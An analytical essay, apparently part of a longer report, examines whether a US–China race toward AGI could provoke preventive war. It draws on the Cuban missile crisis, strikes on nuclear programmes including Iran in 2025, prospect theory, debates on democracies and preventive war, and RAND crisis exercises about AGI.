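In 1962 the United States had about eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union and far more missiles that could reach the other side. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, secretly sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, partly to protect the island's communist government and partly to narrow the gap. The United States discovered the missiles in October using spy planes.

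Copeland interprets the Cuban missile crisis as a US response to expected decline. The missiles would have exposed much more of the United States to a sudden Soviet attack, and the danger would have grown once they were ready to fire. President Kennedy therefore had only days or weeks to act before then. He announced a naval blockade, demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles and prepared to invade, accepting a higher immediate risk of war to avoid a worse position later.

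The recordings of Kennedy's meetings only partly support this reading. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the missiles would alter the balance of power. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, thought they would not, since the Soviet Union could already kill many Americans, and he suggested that the problem was mainly political. Kennedy had warned in September that he would not tolerate such missiles, congressional elections were weeks away, and he feared that giving way would invite pressure on Berlin. If historians who stress these motives are right, Kennedy might have acted much the same way even if he had expected no shift in the balance of power.

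Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. The critical risk formula implies that a government would knowingly run a one in three risk of nuclear war only if it considered the missiles at least a third as bad as the war. That is hard to believe of Kennedy's government, since his defence secretary thought the missiles barely mattered. Kennedy may not have believed those odds when he ordered the blockade, or he may have meant a smaller war.

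The danger was also greater than Kennedy knew. Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against an invasion. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, and the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo at the American ships harassing him. AI sabotage could go wrong in similar ways if junior officers had to interpret an attack before their governments did.

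Both sides took nuclear risks in the Cuban missile crisis, so it does not clearly show whether the leading or the trailing side was bolder. The Soviet Union, which was behind, took the first risk by secretly placing missiles in Cuba, and the United States then made the confrontation public. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey. Those who argue that nuclear superiority helps in a crisis point out that the weaker side retreated, while their critics point to the concessions the United States made.

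### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A strike on a rival's AI laboratory resembles an attack on a nuclear programme more than it does the First World War. Levy cites Israel's strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007, and the 1994 American debate over bombing North Korea's nuclear facilities. In each case the stronger state hoped to keep its rival below a military threshold without fighting a full war.

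In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps statistically analyzed cases from the 1940s to 2000 in which one country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Including plans that were never carried out was an improvement on studying only the attacks, because it let them compare governments that were tempted to attack with governments that were not.

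They found that a state was more likely to attack, or consider attacking, if it had fought the other country before, if the other country was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests. All three are signs of how threatening the new weapons would seem. Chinese and American decision-makers could see most of these signs in each other's countries, which fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and have had disagreements since.

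The study covers the nuclear programmes of countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so it cannot show how often a state would attack a rival that could retaliate with them. Some evidence suggests that states would be much more cautious about attacking such a rival. American and Soviet officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, for example, but neither country did. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. Mazarr's proposed promise not to attack AI programmes would be similar, although data centres are much harder to list than reactors.

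Attacks may also have disappointing results. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the Israeli strike on Iraq's reactor led Saddam Hussein to start a larger and more secret weapons programme. Others think the strike bought valuable time. Decades later, they still disagree about what share of the harm the strike averted, which is s in the critical risk formula. A government planning to bomb a data centre would have to estimate s in advance.

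#### Iran in June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities, scientists and military commanders. The United States joined on 22 June, dropping its largest conventional bombs on the underground enrichment plant at Fordow and striking sites at Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the fighting, and at an American base in Qatar on 23 June. A ceasefire followed the next day.

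An early American intelligence assessment suggested that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by months, while the Pentagon later said the delay was up to two years. International inspectors could not confirm what had happened to Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium.

Two nuclear-armed states were therefore willing to attack Iran, which they feared might acquire nuclear weapons, and neither set off a nuclear war by doing so. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and Israel had already badly damaged its air defences. The case is good evidence that states still use preventive force when they expect to control the escalation. It is much weaker evidence about a strike on China or the United States, because nobody could be as confident of controlling the escalation there.

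American and Chinese decision-makers who saw a strike on a fortified programme end in a ceasefire after twelve days might nevertheless underestimate the risk of trying the same thing against a stronger opponent.

### Counting the peaceful cases

In *Destined for War* (2017), Graham Allison counts 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war, but none of those wars was between two nuclear-armed states. Critics dispute his choice of cases and how he classifies some of them.

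A researcher who studies only wars can badly misjudge how dangerous decline is. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of rival states, and in 100 of them one state expects a steep decline. Ten of those 100 pairs go to war, as do 9 of the other 900. Steep decline raises the chance of war from 1 to 10 per cent, but 90 of the 100 declines end peacefully. A researcher who looked only at the 19 wars would see steep decline in about half of them, which makes it seem a major cause, but would miss the 90 peaceful declines.

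The peaceful cases also help explain why some states do not fight. In 1936 Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, which treaties required it to keep demilitarised, and Britain and France did not respond with force. According to research that Levy cites, Britain expected Germany's growing advantage to be temporary, so it had a reason to wait and rearm. The political scientist Scott Silverstone emphasises another reason, British decision-makers' fear that even a successful attack would leave an unstable peace that few people regarded as legitimate. Their restraint looks unwise in hindsight, though they could not have known how far Hitler would go.

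Statistical tests of whether expected power shifts lead to war have had mixed results. Such tests are difficult partly because researchers have to measure what decision-makers expected, and different governments fear different things. Levy notes that in the 1930s France worried most about the growth of the German army, while Britain worried about German bombers. In 1904 Japan feared a Russian railway across Siberia, a larger Russian fleet in the Pacific and a stronger Russian fortress at Port Arthur. Levy recommends testing several indicators separately, because a single index of national power would hide such differences. The standard indices also don't account for the quality of a country's best AI model.

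Wars between nuclear-armed states are even rarer. The usual examples are the border fighting between the Soviet Union and China in 1969 and between India and Pakistan in 1999. India and Pakistan fought again for four days in May 2025. These conflicts were over territory and terrorism, and none began as an attempt to stop the other side from taking the lead in a new technology.

The absence of such attacks is encouraging, but there have been few opportunities for one. Suppose historians agreed on ten occasions when a nuclear-armed state faced a severe shift in power towards a nuclear-armed rival. If the true chance of a preventive attack were 10 per cent each time, there would still be a 35 per cent chance of seeing none. Ten peaceful cases would be strong evidence against a very high risk, but too few to reliably tell a risk of 10 per cent from a risk of 1 per cent.

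### How losses affect risk-taking

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, explains why people in the experiments Levy cites gambled to avoid a sure loss. People judge an outcome against a reference point, usually what they have now or feel entitled to, and they dislike losses more than they enjoy equal gains.

Levy cites evidence that political decision-makers take excessive risks to keep what they have, and that in a crisis they often conclude that all their options are bad. People also discount future gains more heavily than future losses, so a loss years away may still frighten them. These tendencies make preventive war more attractive to a state that expects to decline.

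Under prospect theory, either side of an AI race could be more willing to take risks, because both could feel that they were losing. The leader would probably take its lead as its reference point and see a rival's progress as a loss. The laggard might compare its position with the rough equality before the breakthrough and also see a loss. People often get used to gains faster than to losses, so a leader could feel entitled to a monopoly it had held for three months while its rival still refused to accept it.

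Writers on war often leave out another part of the theory, which is that people tend to give too much weight to small probabilities. This is one reason people buy insurance. Kahneman and Tversky published estimates of both effects in 1992. In their equations, someone feels a loss of size x roughly as x to the power of 0.88, and treats a 5 per cent chance of losing as if it were about 11 per cent. The table applies these estimates to a choice between a certain loss and a chance of losing everything.

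| Certain loss, as a share of everything | Highest risk a risk-neutral person would accept | Highest risk on the 1992 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | About 64% |
| 5% | 5% | About 2.5% |

People facing a large loss take more risk than a risk-neutral person would, while people facing a small loss take less. If decision-makers thought like this, a government that considered its rival's AGI half as bad as national destruction would be dangerously willing to gamble. A government that considered it a serious but limited setback would accept less nuclear risk than the critical risk formula predicts.

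The estimates come from students choosing between sums of money, so the exact figures are not a reliable guide to a president's choices. The theory is also hard to test on past decisions, because historians have to work out what the reference point was and can easily infer a feeling of loss from the gamble itself. Japan in 1941 is a persuasive case because its decision-makers discussed their dwindling options in detail before they attacked.

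### Whether democracies start preventive wars

Randall Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) finds that declining authoritarian states have preferred preventive war, but that no democracy has ever started one. Democracies have instead accommodated the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength, depending on whether the rising state was also a democracy. If this pattern held in an AI race, the United States would be less dangerous than China whether it was ahead or behind.

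Schweller uses a common definition of war, which requires at least 1,000 battle deaths. The data set behind that definition contains 118 international wars between 1816 and 1980, 67 between states and 51 mainly colonial. He limits his argument to democracies facing strong opponents because he thinks public opinion and democratic institutions do little to prevent attacks on weak ones. He also accepts that authoritarian states do not always attack. France, for example, stayed out of the war between Austria and Prussia in 1866, although the winner was likely to unite much of Germany.

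Elections are one possible explanation. Schweller quotes British prime minister Stanley Baldwin, who told the House of Commons that campaigning for rearmament against Germany would have lost him an election. If voters would not pay for weapons, they were unlikely to support starting a war. Levy also cites strong evidence that democratic decision-makers are more likely than authoritarian ones to lose office after losing a war.

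In *Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (2008), Levy criticised the claim, and he still considers it too strong. He cites Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt as a case where the preventive motive was important. Israel had learned of a large Czech weapons sale to Egypt, expected another war anyway and could not get enough arms of its own to feel safe. American politicians also used the fear of an Iraqi nuclear weapon to justify the wars against Iraq in 1991 and especially in 2003.

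The attacks on Iran in 2025 are further evidence against any general rule that democracies reject preventive force. Schweller's narrower claim holds up better, because Iraq and Iran, unlike China, were much weaker than the United States. Egypt in 1956 is a harder case, because it was larger than Israel and the arms sale threatened to make it stronger, though Israel also had British and French support.

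Even the narrower claim is of limited use for AI. Major powers have rarely been both democratic and in steep decline, so there are few cases to test it against. Voters also have less influence over covert sabotage than over war. An American president could approve a cyberattack on a Chinese data centre without a public debate, and the public might learn of it only after China had retaliated.

### Crisis games about AGI

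In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, players act as senior American officials on the National Security Council's Principals Committee. In each game, someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion of a crisis. The players work out what it means for the United States, consider options from their staffs and recommend a course of action to the president.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, the players read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company told them that it had passed a threshold it considered AGI, and asked for government support. The United States therefore went from fearing that it would fall behind to possibly being ahead.

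The players argued about whether to believe either claim. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and some wanted to give American laboratories access to sensitive or classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage.

Players who thought AI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. According to Predd and colleagues, players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about losing to China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American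 advantage for an understanding with China.

All the players had the same facts about who was ahead, so their disagreement came from what they believed AGI would do and what they feared most, not from the United States' position in the race. This supports Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on beliefs. It also suggests that the choice of advisers could affect American policy as much as a change in the gap between the two countries.

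A side's position in the race may still matter. RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise, published in March 2026, confronted its players with a sudden Chinese advantage, and they favoured an aggressive response, as theories of preventive war would predict of a state that had just fallen behind. But "aggressive" can cover anything from emergency spending to sabotage. The exercise also had no matching scenario in which the United States gained the sudden advantage, so it cannot show whether falling behind made the players more aggressive.

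In Robot Insurgency, another exercise from the series, the players also had to decide who was responsible for the crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs in which players chose incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. Such confusion would be dangerous after a cyberattack, when some advisers might want to retaliate against China while others wanted to shut down a malfunctioning AI system.

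A separate game, Intelligence Rising, has teams for different countries and AI companies. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 players, including former officials and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely, and within an hour the two nuclear powers were close to war. The American team tried to protect its lead by economic means, but the moderator decided how dangerous that would be.

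Games like these can show what people argue about and which options they overlook. Rich Girven of RAND sees them as a way to get feedback on policies that are still largely speculative. A game can reveal that a plan depends on information nobody has, or that a response needs faster decisions than the government can make. Games cannot measure the probability of war, because each scenario has been run only a few times, its writers choose the crisis, and the players do not face the consequences of what they recommend.

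Players in crisis games may be more aggressive than real officials because nothing is at stake, or more cautious because they know colleagues are watching. Reid Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied records of American political-military games from the Cold War and found that the officials and experts who played them were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But they were playing mostly in an established nuclear rivalry, and none of them had to consider that an adversary's new technology might soon disarm their country.

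A more basic limitation of RAND's exercises for comparing the two sides is that they have an American committee but no Chinese one. A better test would give American and Chinese teams the same estimates of the AI gap, swap which country was ahead in half of the runs, and record the highest nuclear risk that each team would accept before it knew what the other had done. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, recommended an exercise on a question close to this one, in which American officials would test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI (CNAS, 2026).
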